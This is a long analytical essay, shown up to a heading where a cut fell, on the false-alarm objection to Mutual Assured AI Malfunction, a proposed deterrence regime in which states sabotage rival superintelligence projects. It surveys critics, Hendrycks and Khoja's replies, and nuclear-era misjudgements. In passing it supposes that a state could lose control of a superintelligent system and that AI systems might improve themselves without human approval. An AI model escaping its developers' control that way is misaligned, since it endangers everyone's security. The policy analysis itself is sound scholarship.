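# Misperception and False Alarms in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: The Objection and the Replies

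## What MAIM proposes and what it says about mistaken attacks (March 2025)

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between great powers developing advanced AI. Each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that would give one country sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the idea in March 2025. Critics soon objected that no government can see a rival's AI progress clearly enough to make such threats safely. They argued that a government could mistake harmless work for a bid for dominance, attack it, and start the conflict that the threats are meant to prevent.

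Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. Their acronym, MAIM, echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. In the Lawfare podcast episode *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said he used the name largely to allude to MAD, but that "this isn't just a repeat of nuclear history".

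### The argument

The proposal starts from what a state could do if it alone had superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence to speed up every kind of weapons research at once. It could give the state "subnuclear dominance", for instance through a cyberweapon that can wreck a rival's critical infrastructure while leaving its nuclear deterrent intact. A greater advantage would be a "strategic monopoly", in which the state no longer had to fear retaliation because it could locate every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or shoot down whatever a rival fired back. Promises of peaceful use would not reassure its rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their later defence of the proposal, that Russia would take no solace in American assurances.

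Even if the builder means well, rivals would still have reason to worry, because the builder might lose control of the system. The most likely route to superintelligence, on this account, is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design the next generation. Hendrycks gave the podcast a rough example, in which a company with about 200 researchers suddenly has 100,000 artificial ones working around the clock at 100 times human speed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that builds superintelligence can undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and everyone's security if it loses control.

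The next premise is that rivals can watch a frontier AI project and disrupt it. Such projects need huge data centres, which satellites can see and which give off too much heat to go underground easily, and most AI companies guard their secrets poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a state should expect to lose its project "if any rival believes" that the project poses an unacceptable risk. A government that foresees this has little reason to start one, so the threat may deter it without anyone carrying it out.

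*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM mainly as a description. Its abstract says MAIM already describes the situation of the AI superpowers, although a TIME article by the same authors, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, says more cautiously that such a dynamic "may soon" arrive. In answer to a question it raises itself, the paper also denies that it is a call to attack anyone.

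### A trigger that depends on belief

That conclusion depends on what a rival "believes", so a harmless project can still provoke sabotage if a rival misjudges it. The rival could be wrong about how capable the AI is, how fast it is improving, what its owners intend, or whether they can control it.

The word "any" also matters, because it means that the most nervous rival capable of an attack sets the threshold for one. If three rivals watch the same project, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance in a given year of wrongly judging it an imminent threat, the chance that at least one makes that mistake is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. These figures are invented, and real intelligence services share information and make correlated mistakes. Still, adding another rival able to attack cannot lower the risk unless that rival also helps to correct the others' mistakes.

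Under MAD, an attack triggers retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear power can tolerate its enemy's arsenal and respond only when missiles are launched, which it can usually detect and trace to their source. MAIM has no equivalent event. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference but do not think it weakens their case. MAD rests on retaliation, they say, whereas under MAIM states disrupt a project when they perceive it as an imminent threat. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Strategists would usually call much of this preventive attack, because it is meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage rather than to answer an attack under way.

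The difference also changes the risk of waiting. A country whose submarines can survive a first strike can risk doubting a warning, since it can still hit back if the warning is true. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Mazarr argues that this secure second strike was the real foundation of the Cold War peace and concludes that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD. He somewhat understates how much both superpowers worried about losing their forces on the ground, which gave them reason to hurry too, but the contrast holds. If superintelligence does what the MAIM paper warns of, a state that waits for certainty may no longer be able to strike back.

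### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues call any attack on a rival's AI project a maiming attack. They rank states' options on an escalation ladder that starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally broader hostilities that may extend well beyond AI. Hendrycks told the podcast that he considered physical strikes "pretty needless" because less hostile means would be enough.

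*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes two uses for an escalation ladder. It gives the target a chance to back down before the damage grows, and it lets an attacker who is unsure whether milder measures will work try them first. One could add that a mistake on a low rung does less harm than a mistake on a high one. Quietly slowing down a harmless project does some damage, but less than bombing it.

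Covert sabotage, on the low rungs of the escalation ladder, works best when the victim mistakes it for an ordinary technical fault, but it can serve as a warning only if the victim recognizes it as sabotage. The victim then has to judge how much worse is coming.

### What the authors say about error

Hendrycks and colleagues address two possible mistakes. A state might misread a harmless project and attack it, or the target might mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war.

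To keep attacks from being misread, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that AI powers explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance, much as nuclear rivals did. Each side's readiness to sabotage rival AI projects should be common knowledge, so that everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. The victim of a cyberattack on a data centre would then recognise it as a response to one AI project and be less likely to retaliate with something larger. The paper also recommends that states build large data centres far from cities, which would not prevent a mistaken attack but would limit the number of people it could kill.

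*Superintelligence Strategy* says that states need to tell destabilising AI projects apart from acceptable ones, so that nobody maims a data centre that merely runs consumer services. Because espionage alone may not be enough for this, the paper proposes that states use the threat of maiming as leverage to obtain inspections. It cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to show that they were not hiding military preparations. In the longer term, it envisions AI verifiers that would examine code and activity inside a facility and report only whether it was keeping to the agreed limits, without revealing commercial or military secrets. Whether states could obtain such verification in time became one of the main points of dispute.

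*Superintelligence Strategy* identifies one source of false alarm. It says that fortifying a giant data centre against attack would be slow and extremely expensive, but that rumours of a rival doing so could cause fear even if they were untrue. It therefore suggests formal understandings not to build such defences, modelled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

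The authors saw the problem of mistaken attacks, but it is less clear how far they thought they had solved it. A table in the paper sorts the tasks of AI policy into "tame" technical problems and "wicked" ones, which are open-ended and tend to produce new difficulties each time someone tries to solve them. It classes preparing cyberattacks on data centres as tame. The wicked problems include defining thresholds, signalling intent, surveilling rival projects and adapting verification as AI changes. This sorting implies that, under MAIM, knowing when to attack is harder than being able to attack.

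### False alarms and missed threats

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a 2025 essay by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, defines the two kinds of error that worry critics. A false alarm, or false positive, means judging a rival's project to be an imminent threat when it is not. In Arnold's example, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. A missed threat, or false negative, means failing to recognize a threat that is real. In his example of this, American spies fail to notice that China has adopted a powerful new model design, and Washington does nothing until it is too late.

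Unless its intelligence improves, a state can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Let *p* be a government's estimate of the probability that a rival's project is a real threat, *M* the loss from ignoring a real threat, and *F* the loss from attacking a harmless project. Assume for simplicity that a justified attack succeeds and causes no loss. The expected loss is then *pM* from waiting and (1 − *p*)*F* from attacking, so attacking is the better choice once *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If missing a real threat is nine times as bad as a mistaken attack, that threshold is 10 per cent. A government with accurate probability estimates that attacked at exactly that threshold would hit a harmless project nine times out of ten.

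*Superintelligence Strategy* describes *M* as a threat to national survival, which lowers the threshold. But a mistaken attack on a nuclear-armed country could also end in catastrophe, so *F* is not small either. Only better intelligence reduces both errors at once, so much of the debate is about observability, or how well one state can see and interpret another's AI progress.

### Two kinds of nuclear-era error

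Some of the best-known nuclear scares were false warnings of an attack in progress. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, reported a Soviet missile attack. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to telephone the president when he learned in another call that the early-warning systems showed nothing. UPI (2019) reports that an officer had loaded a war-games tape into the wrong machine, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* attributes the alarm to routine testing of an overworked computer system. Five weeks earlier, a warning system had reported a submarine-launched missile off the coast of Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) records that Brzezinski's military assistant wondered how to use his "remaining four or five minutes".

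In the most famous case, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the warning false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar never confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the satellite sensors.

Governments have also misjudged a rival's capabilities or intentions. In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had brought the official American estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers.

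Each side misjudged the other's intent during Able Archer 83, a November 1983 exercise in which NATO rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet forces raised their alert levels and the Soviet Union suspended air traffic during the exercise, as The Week recounted in *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*. In 1984 American intelligence concluded that Soviet leaders had seen no genuine danger of imminent war. A presidential advisory board later reviewed the evidence and found that the Soviet fear had been real. Historians still disagree about how strong that fear was.

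The same kind of error led to war in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, largely on the claim that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding a nuclear programme. Investigators later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. One of the main pieces of evidence was a shipment of aluminium tubes. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for uranium centrifuges, while experts at the Department of Energy correctly thought they were for ordinary rockets.

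These comparisons come from the general historical record. Arnold, MIRI, and Wildeford and Delaney mention none of these episodes, though Wildeford and Delaney note that a misread signal could start a nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the Cuban Missile Crisis and two preventive attacks that never happened: Bertrand Russell's proposal to strike the Soviet Union before it grew too strong, and American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point mentions Sputnik, the satellite whose launch in 1957 surprised the US government.

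The error behind a mistaken maiming attack would be more like the misjudgements about Iraq or the missile gap than the NORAD alarm. A missile warning is specific, and other sensors can check it within minutes. Even the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 left physical evidence, which weather aircraft collected on paper filters. According to the Modern War Institute article, some senior American officials still refused to believe it, and there is unlikely to be an equivalent of those filters for superintelligence. An analyst looking at a rival's data centre would face a similar problem to the analysts who assessed Iraq's aluminium tubes, since the same chips can run a chatbot or an intelligence recursion.

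But there is usually more time. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, far longer than four or five minutes, although some critics expect it to go much faster. More time helps only if it brings better evidence and leaders act on it. Belief in a missile gap ended because satellites began to photograph Soviet launch sites. When the invasion of Iraq began, UN inspectors had been back at work for almost four months and had found no stockpiles.

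## The critics' case that states would misread each other (March to August 2025)

A government watching a rival's AI programme would not know which moment to watch for. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised this problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary that RAND published on 13 March, within days of the MAIM paper. In a passage that Mazarr quotes in his later essay, they expect each side to study the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia" and predict a great deal of misperception. They warn that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

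Close surveillance often calms an arms competition by replacing rumours with facts, but the RAND critics expect the opposite here because nobody has settled what a dangerous AI project looks like. Analysts told to look harder will find more events that might be the critical moment, such as a laboratory that suddenly stops publishing, and will have no standard for dismissing them.

Wildeford and Delaney's article appeared on 2 April and credits the RAND commentary for some of its points. They argue that the moment to respond is hard to identify because AI development has a "salami slicing problem": a country can advance in steps so small that no single one seems to justify a response. They ask where China would draw the line if the United States moved gradually towards superintelligence. Even when the work happens in the open, a foreign government may be unable to judge how dangerous the resulting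 system would be in a conflict. A government that waits for an obvious threshold may therefore wait too long, while one that fears doing so may respond at an arbitrary step.

Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, records the counter-argument that vague lines can deter too. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia is probably more careful than it would be if it expected no response. This is a fair point about deterrence, but it helps less with mistakes. A pilot can usually tell when he has crossed a border, whereas an AI company that does not know where China's line lies can cross it without noticing, and Chinese analysts can wrongly believe that it has.

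### Red lines that outsiders cannot monitor

David Abecassis of MIRI turned this complaint into a test in *Refining MAIM*, published on 11 April. He lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line, the act that a state says will provoke its response. A rival must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, and the state making the threat must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. Abecassis thinks MAIM fails mainly on these three conditions.

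Hendrycks had offered fully automated AI research as an example of a red line. Abecassis replies that this line is too close to the disaster it is meant to prevent. He sees only a short distance between companies letting AI systems write software on their own, which may be acceptable, and a decisive weapon. Governments would need extremely precise monitoring and a very fast response to intervene between the two.

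Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that would make automated research possible, creates a different problem. Frontier models improve at many things at once, so a company trying to build a better programming assistant will probably also build a better AI researcher. Developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be even at a task as narrow as finding software vulnerabilities. Further tuning after training can also add considerable abilities that the developers did not foresee, as can "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks.

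A foreign intelligence service has to make the same judgement from a distance, partly by interpreting what developers say to one another. Better spying would help only up to a point, because even a spy who copied every file would still face the developers' uncertainty. Abecassis's point applies less to a recursion that is already running, because thousands of AI systems doing research might be easier to observe than a model's untested abilities.

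Abecassis's remedy is to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which are easier to monitor with inspectors and satellites. But this would reduce misreadings partly by changing what counts as a violation. A very large data centre would cross the line whatever its owner meant to do with it, so an attack on a harmless one would no longer count as a misreading. Abecassis accepts that such a line would also delay some of AI's benefits.

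*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI paper from May 2025, states that a system of mutual sabotage threats is stable only if each side has both enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage. Governments could easily acquire the ability to sabotage before they have enough visibility.

### Counting chips

Jason Ross Arnold gave the objection its fullest treatment on 14 August, in the AI Frontiers essay that supplied the definitions of false alarm and missed threat. In his scenario, American analysts misread the Chinese chip stockpile. Officials in Washington then activate sabotage plans, unless the plans have already activated automatically, and China might retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish consumer data centres from dangerous projects, but Arnold is "not optimistic" that either government would do so accurately and in time.

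One reason is that analysts would be measuring the wrong things. They can count chips and data centres and estimate computing power, but Arnold thinks the MAIM paper relies too heavily on these measures. Satellite images can't show progress that comes from a new algorithm, a new model architecture or a way of learning more from less data.

His evidence is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Goldstein and Salib (2025) write in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that it matched recent American models such as OpenAI's o1 and caused "something of a panic" in the United States. Arnold notes that DeepSeek spent considerably less than American developers spent on their frontier models, needed much less infrastructure, and gave part of the credit to better algorithms. He quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security publication,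 which reported that senior policymakers from the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. The publication took this as a sign that the intelligence agencies had not warned them.

R1 is an example of underestimating a rival, so it supports Arnold's fear of missed threats more directly than his fear of false alarms. It still weakens the link between hardware and ability that the imaginary analysts rely on when they see the stockpiled chips, but it does not show that a large stockpile is often harmless. An agency that has just missed one Chinese advance may also have a reason to report the next one sooner and on thinner evidence. The public reaction that Goldstein and Salib describe was a call for the United States to win the AI race.

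### Speed, dispersal and spying

MAIM depends on a period in which a breakthrough is visible but not yet decisive, and Arnold's second objection is that rapid progress could shrink this period to almost nothing. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* described a "fast takeoff" lasting minutes, hours or days. Researchers dispute how fast a real recursion would go, but the extreme case can affect a government's decisions even if the government doesn't think it likely. A government with an ambiguous report can attack or wait for a clearer one, and it gains less by waiting when it believes it has less time.

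Intelligence services would also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, each decentralised to some degree, and several more in allied European countries. He thinks China may find the task easier for now, because Western companies guard their secrets poorly. Leading Chinese firms are harder to infiltrate because they have close ties to a state that can watch its own citizens with few restrictions, although many publish their models openly. If Arnold is right about this imbalance, Washington is more likely to misjudge Beijing than the other way round, and the secrecy of Chinese laboratories would put them at risk of mistaken attack.

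Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI-assisted verification to help once development becomes less centralised. Arnold answers that these tools do not exist and may not arrive until progress towards superintelligence has passed critical thresholds.

Until then states must rely heavily on espionage, and Arnold's fourth problem is that spying can itself start a crisis. The Cold War superpowers tolerated some of each other's spying, though botched missions sometimes came close to causing dangerous escalation. Arnold doubts that governments would be as tolerant when the same operation could reveal both how near a rival is to superintelligence and how to get there first. MAIM adds a difficulty that he does not mention, because espionage is the lowest rung of its escalation ladder. A company that finds an intruder in its network cannot easily tell whether the intruder came to look, to copy or to break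 something, so spying meant to prevent a false alarm in one state could cause one in the other.

### Deception and the fear of being struck first

Arnold expects states to mislead their rivals by understating their progress, because a country that appears to be behind is less likely to be sabotaged. These states might use disinformation that advanced AI helps to design. At first, this would cause rivals to miss threats. But if the United States then caught China lying, it would have less reason to believe later Chinese reassurances, even true ones.

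Wildeford and Delaney describe an American strategy with a similar effect. Washington could promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, fortify them, and deliberately make their progress hard to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without strong coordination about red lines. Such secrecy might discourage an attacker who did not know where to strike, but it would also hide evidence that could show a project was harmless.

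Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe how such concealment could lead to nuclear war. They suppose that frontier projects become very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, leaving missiles as the only credible threat. One country has started to hide its most advanced work, and its rival wrongly concludes that a particular data centre is training the most capable system yet. With no milder option left, the rival considers firing missiles at the data centre to uphold deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence on these grounds, because they think an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear escalation, and they cannot say which risk is greater.

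Arnold's essay also describes a spiral that does not require either side to believe the other is planning aggression. Each government expects to be attacked if it appears close to superintelligence, so it concludes that it should attack first. Each knows that the other is reasoning the same way, which makes striking early even more attractive. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this pattern in the nuclear standoff as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

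The pattern fits AI projects less well than missile silos. A nuclear first strike can destroy the weapons the victim would use to retaliate, but wrecking a rival's data centre leaves its hackers and missiles intact. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article similarly saw no general reason why sabotaging a rival's project would stop the rival from sabotaging yours. Striking first would protect a country only if it also disabled the rival's means of attack, or if the rival's AI project was about to supply them. Fear of attack could more plausibly drive a government to speed up its own project. Mazarr argues that a country that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent the attack, so the threat of sabotage gives each side a reason to race through the dangerous period.

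### How an alarm becomes a mistaken attack

Most of the projects a careful government attacks could still be harmless, as an example shows. Its figures are invented and don't come from the critics. Under the earlier rule, if *M*, the loss from missing a real threat, is again nine times *F*, the loss from a mistaken attack, the government attacks once the probability *p* of a real threat exceeds 10 per cent.

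Suppose that 2 per cent of the projects under assessment are real threats. The government's analysts raise the alarm over 90 per cent of the real threats and also, wrongly, over 10 per cent of the harmless projects. Out of 1,000 assessments, 20 concern real threats, and 18 of these set off an alarm. The other 980 concern harmless projects, and 98 of these set off an alarm as well. After an alarm, then,

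*p* = 18 / (18 + 98) ≈ 15.5 per cent.

This is above the threshold, so the government attacks, although about 84 per cent of such attacks hit harmless projects. The government has followed its rule correctly, and its analysts are right nine times out of ten, but most of its alarms are false because real threats are rare.

More frequent scrutiny makes false alarms more likely if it only repeats the same assessment. If a harmless project has a 10 per cent chance of setting off an alarm in one assessment, the chance of at least one false alarm over twelve monthly assessments with independent errors is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent. The chance is the same for twelve harmless laboratories each assessed once, so Chinese analysts monitoring Arnold's dozen American laboratories might face a similar risk.

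The chance of attack equals the 72 per cent chance of a false alarm only if the government resets *p* to 2 per cent every month. It might do so if it thought a harmless project could turn dangerous at any time. A government that counted earlier clean reports in the project's favour would be less likely to attack. After one clean month, a single alarm would only raise *p* back to 2 per cent.

Checking again after an alarm also helps. If a second, independent assessment finds nothing, *p* falls from 15.5 per cent to 2 per cent, and if it too raises the alarm, *p* rises to about 62 per cent. But a second assessment takes time, which Arnold fears governments will not have. It also requires different evidence, because two reports based on the same stockpile of chips are not independent.

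The model also assumes that a justified attack always works and has no harmful consequences. An attack might fail or start a war, and either possibility would make a sensible government demand more certainty. The model leaves out deception by the target. It also treats attack as a single act, although governments can choose among measures of varying severity, and the milder ones have lower thresholds. If quiet sabotage of a harmless project did so little harm that *M* was 99 times *F*, the threshold would be 1 per cent, and the government would sabotage every project on its list without waiting for an alarm.

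Something like this happened in Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, two war games that Abecassis describes in MIRI's essay. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. Abecassis calls this pattern stable but warns that the sample is small. It suggests that low-level sabotage, mistaken or not, need not lead to war, but also that it may fail to stop the projects that really are dangerous.

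### Leaders who hesitate

The example also assumes that leaders would order an attack based on a 15.5 per cent chance that the threat was real, which Wildeford and Delaney doubt. Governments regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable, so they would need to be very sure that a rival's system was about to prove decisive. China might fail to understand what was happening in the United States and do nothing. The United States could make the same error about China.

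The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had made a similar argument in March, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. North Korea correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons, and superintelligence is much harder to define or recognise than a bomb. He expected leaders to be strongly tempted to pretend that nothing important was happening. But he also described the record of preemptive war as full of errors in both directions.

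These two fears are unlikely to be fully justified at the same time. If leaders insist on near certainty, few false alarms will end in an attack, but a rival can race with little fear of one. If they will act on a 15 per cent chance, the threat is more credible, but most of the resulting attacks will be mistakes. Abecassis writes that deep uncertainty could either make governments cautious or feed worst-case thinking and assumptions of hostile intent. The same American president invaded Iraq and, within a few years, tolerated North Korea's bomb.

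## Hendrycks and Khoja's reply and how well it answers the objection (September 2025)

Hendrycks began answering the critics in the spring of 2025. In a post on X, quoted in MIRI's essay, he gave his example of a red line, fully automated research by thousands of AI systems. He said that such a recursion "would likely take months" and that rivals could discern it and disrupt it. A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article makes the same points in almost the same words. One of the MAIM paper's authors probably wrote it, since it refers to what "we discuss" in the paper. The comment adds that red lines can change over time and that governments can limit misunderstandings through official talks and unofficial meetings of experts.

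Another commenter there defended MAIM but conceded more, agreeing that limited visibility makes it less stable than MAD. The commenter thought this would cause little trouble while AI companies had "terrible security" and there were few frontier data centres.

Hendrycks had a similar view of American security. He told the Lawfare podcast in March that the United States was "basically an open book" on AI, because Chinese spies could read the companies' internal messages and pressure Chinese researchers with family in China. He also imagined a future crisis in which Beijing knew more about American AI companies than Washington did, because Washington had stopped requiring the companies to report on their work. An American president trying to calm such a crisis might not know whether his reassurances were true.

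Delaney agrees that American companies probably can't stop China from tracking their technical progress, but he argues that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder than spying on its development. Chinese analysts could know exactly what an American laboratory had built and still misjudge how it would affect the balance of power. Delaney also reports that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, which makes a missed threat more likely than a false alarm. Lax American security also doesn't help Washington see into Chinese laboratories, which Arnold expected to be harder to observe.

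### Whether any race would be as dangerous

Hendrycks and Khoja published their full reply, "AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option," in AI Frontiers on 22 September 2025. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which had published Arnold's critique the month before, and Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety. They concede much of the critics' case, writing that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict and could plausibly drive states to escalate early or by mistake.

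Hendrycks and Khoja attribute the danger to building superintelligence rather than to MAIM, and say that critics such as Arnold and the RAND group have mistaken a complaint about AI races for a complaint about deterrence. They consider escalation unavoidable if states are rational and do nothing to cooperate. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even choose preventive war once it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. In their account, MAIM would manage this existing incentive to attack through warnings, graduated responses and inspections.

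This answers the objection only if states would attack anyway. They probably would at the lowest rungs of the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and military hackers need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects or prepare attacks on its data centres, since that is already their job.

The case is much weaker for missile strikes. Zvi thought it strange to treat MAIM as the default, because states have rarely launched preventive strikes even when these made strategic sense. Delaney puts the chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it at about 70 per cent. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, which makes the chance of both 42 per cent. He gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down, which brings his estimate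 for the whole MAIM prediction to about 25 per cent. A commenter on Delaney's Substack gave separate estimates of roughly 95 per cent for low-level Chinese sabotage and 20 per cent for direct strikes. These are personal guesses, but none of the three writers considers a serious attack so certain that a doctrine could only make it safer.

Hendrycks and Khoja's discussion of norms weakens their baseline, which is that governments would attack anyway. They accept that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect this to change, noting that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They write that norms should become "more accepting of efforts to disrupt it". But if today's norms are holding governments back, not all of those governments would attack anyway. Relaxing the norms would remove a restraint that also protects harmless projects.

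A doctrine of sabotage could add risk in more practical ways too. A government that adopts one has to prepare attacks, assign people to look for targets and settle the legal justification in advance. When an ambiguous report arrives, an attack is already prepared, and officials who advise waiting have to argue against an agreed policy. The rival may also discover the preparations and mistake them for the start of an attack.

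The RAND critics had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the aggression, and that sabotage is self-defence. That may be fair when the target is making such a bid. But if foreign analysts have mistaken a cloud computing service for one, the sabotage is an unprovoked attack, and the target's government may well respond accordingly.

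### Sabotage as a message

Hendrycks and Khoja consider what would happen if a rival pursued superintelligence at all costs. Other states would escalate step by step, starting with mild sabotage to show their discomfort. Because these states would have tied their worst threats to a recursion, the rival would have a reason to choose less dangerous methods. This could reduce false alarms as well as real dangers, because a real recursion will stand out more clearly if ordinary developers avoid anything resembling one.

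Starting low on the escalation ladder also makes an early mistake less harmful. MIRI's essay notes that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can restore a version saved before any interference. A harmless project hit by a mistaken cyberattack might therefore lose only some progress, and its owners might have a chance to explain themselves. The same recovery would help a dangerous project, however, so an attacker convinced of the threat might soon escalate.

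Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a project whether or not the victim could identify the saboteur. This is correct about deterrence, since a government that expects its project to fail has less reason to fund it, whoever causes the failure. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early attacks to serve as a message when all other communication has failed. For that, the victim needs to know who attacked, because the victim of an anonymous attack does not learn which country objects, what it objects to or what would satisfy it.

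It is reasonable to infer that a victim might also mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage, a danger Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss. Large training runs fail often. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model, and attributed most to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Engineers would normally replace the faulty part and carry on, but if their government has told them to expect sabotage, an unusual run of faults could look like the first rung of the escalation ladder, and the government might retaliate for an attack that never took place.

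Misreading an attack higher up the escalation ladder could be catastrophic. Delaney observes that China apparently has no long-range missiles that Washington would recognise as non-nuclear if they were fired at the United States. American officers who saw a conventional strike on a data centre approaching might think a nuclear war had begun. He adds that AI infrastructure is so closely connected to economic and military power that even a limited attack could seem more hostile than intended.

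Hendrycks and Khoja rebut the complaint that MAIM lacks a guaranteed second strike by distinguishing disruption from retaliation. But this distinction doesn't settle how a wrongly attacked country would react, which largely determines whether a mistake leads to war.

The journalist Robert Wright interviewed Hendrycks for a podcast released on the day the MAIM paper appeared, and explained in *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction* why he was unconvinced. Wright suspects that China finds American restrictions on chip exports more threatening than American officials realise. Hendrycks and his two co-authors all support these restrictions. A stable form of MAIM would require each government to know when its rival feels threatened, and Wright thinks the United States has historically been very bad at this.

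### Vague red lines

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the complaint that MAIM lacks red lines by saying that it has one, because an intelligence recursion would clearly warrant disruption. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems eager to test that limit. Laws often rely on loose terms such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would not work, and they want continuing talks to make the lines clearer.

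The cyberattack example has the same weakness as the comparison with Russian jets. A country that brings down a power grid knows what it is doing, but AI researchers can approach a vague line without noticing. Wildeford and Delaney mention a similar nuclear threat in the 2018 US nuclear posture review for the opposite purpose, to warn that China would risk nuclear war if it used a cyberattack to sabotage an American AI project.

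The legal comparison also leaves out court procedure. A court that applies the word "reasonable" hears both sides, examines evidence and usually allows an appeal. Under MAIM, the frightened state would secretly interpret its own vague rule and enforce it.

Even a line drawn at fully autonomous research is unclear in practice. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes a similar line, proposed by an international group of scientists in 2024, that no AI system should improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance. The paper notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. A laboratory might have its AI systems do all the work and ask a tired manager to sign off on the results each evening. If experts have not agreed whether that counts as human approval, two rival intelligence services could easily disagree about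 it.

### How long a recursion would take

Abecassis had warned that a recursion might run too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean days to weeks, and reply that, according to most projections, superintelligence would come months to years after a recursion starts. On the podcast, Hendrycks had suggested about a year. Delaney also thinks months to years is likely, though he notes that an unexpected algorithmic breakthrough could still catch China off guard.

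The length of a recursion matters because it limits how often a government can check before acting. In the earlier example, the chance that the threat was real was 15.5 per cent after one alarm and about 62 per cent after a second independent alarm. A third would raise it to about 94 per cent. If each independent check takes a month, a six-month recursion leaves time for three checks and a decision, but a two-week recursion ends before the first check is complete.

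So the "months to years" estimate, if correct, answers a large part of the objection, but not all of it, because a government can start responding only when its analysts notice the recursion. Abecassis expects AI to speed up research smoothly, with no obvious starting date. A commenter on Delaney's Substack adds that even the target of an attack cannot tell how far it is from a recursion or how quickly one would lead to superintelligence. A cautious rival might therefore believe that the recursion was already in its fifth month.

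If drawing the line at recursion proves too late, Hendrycks and Khoja would use the inspections that MAIM brings about to enforce earlier lines. Their answer to the problem of speed therefore depends on states having agreed to inspections.

### Threats before transparency

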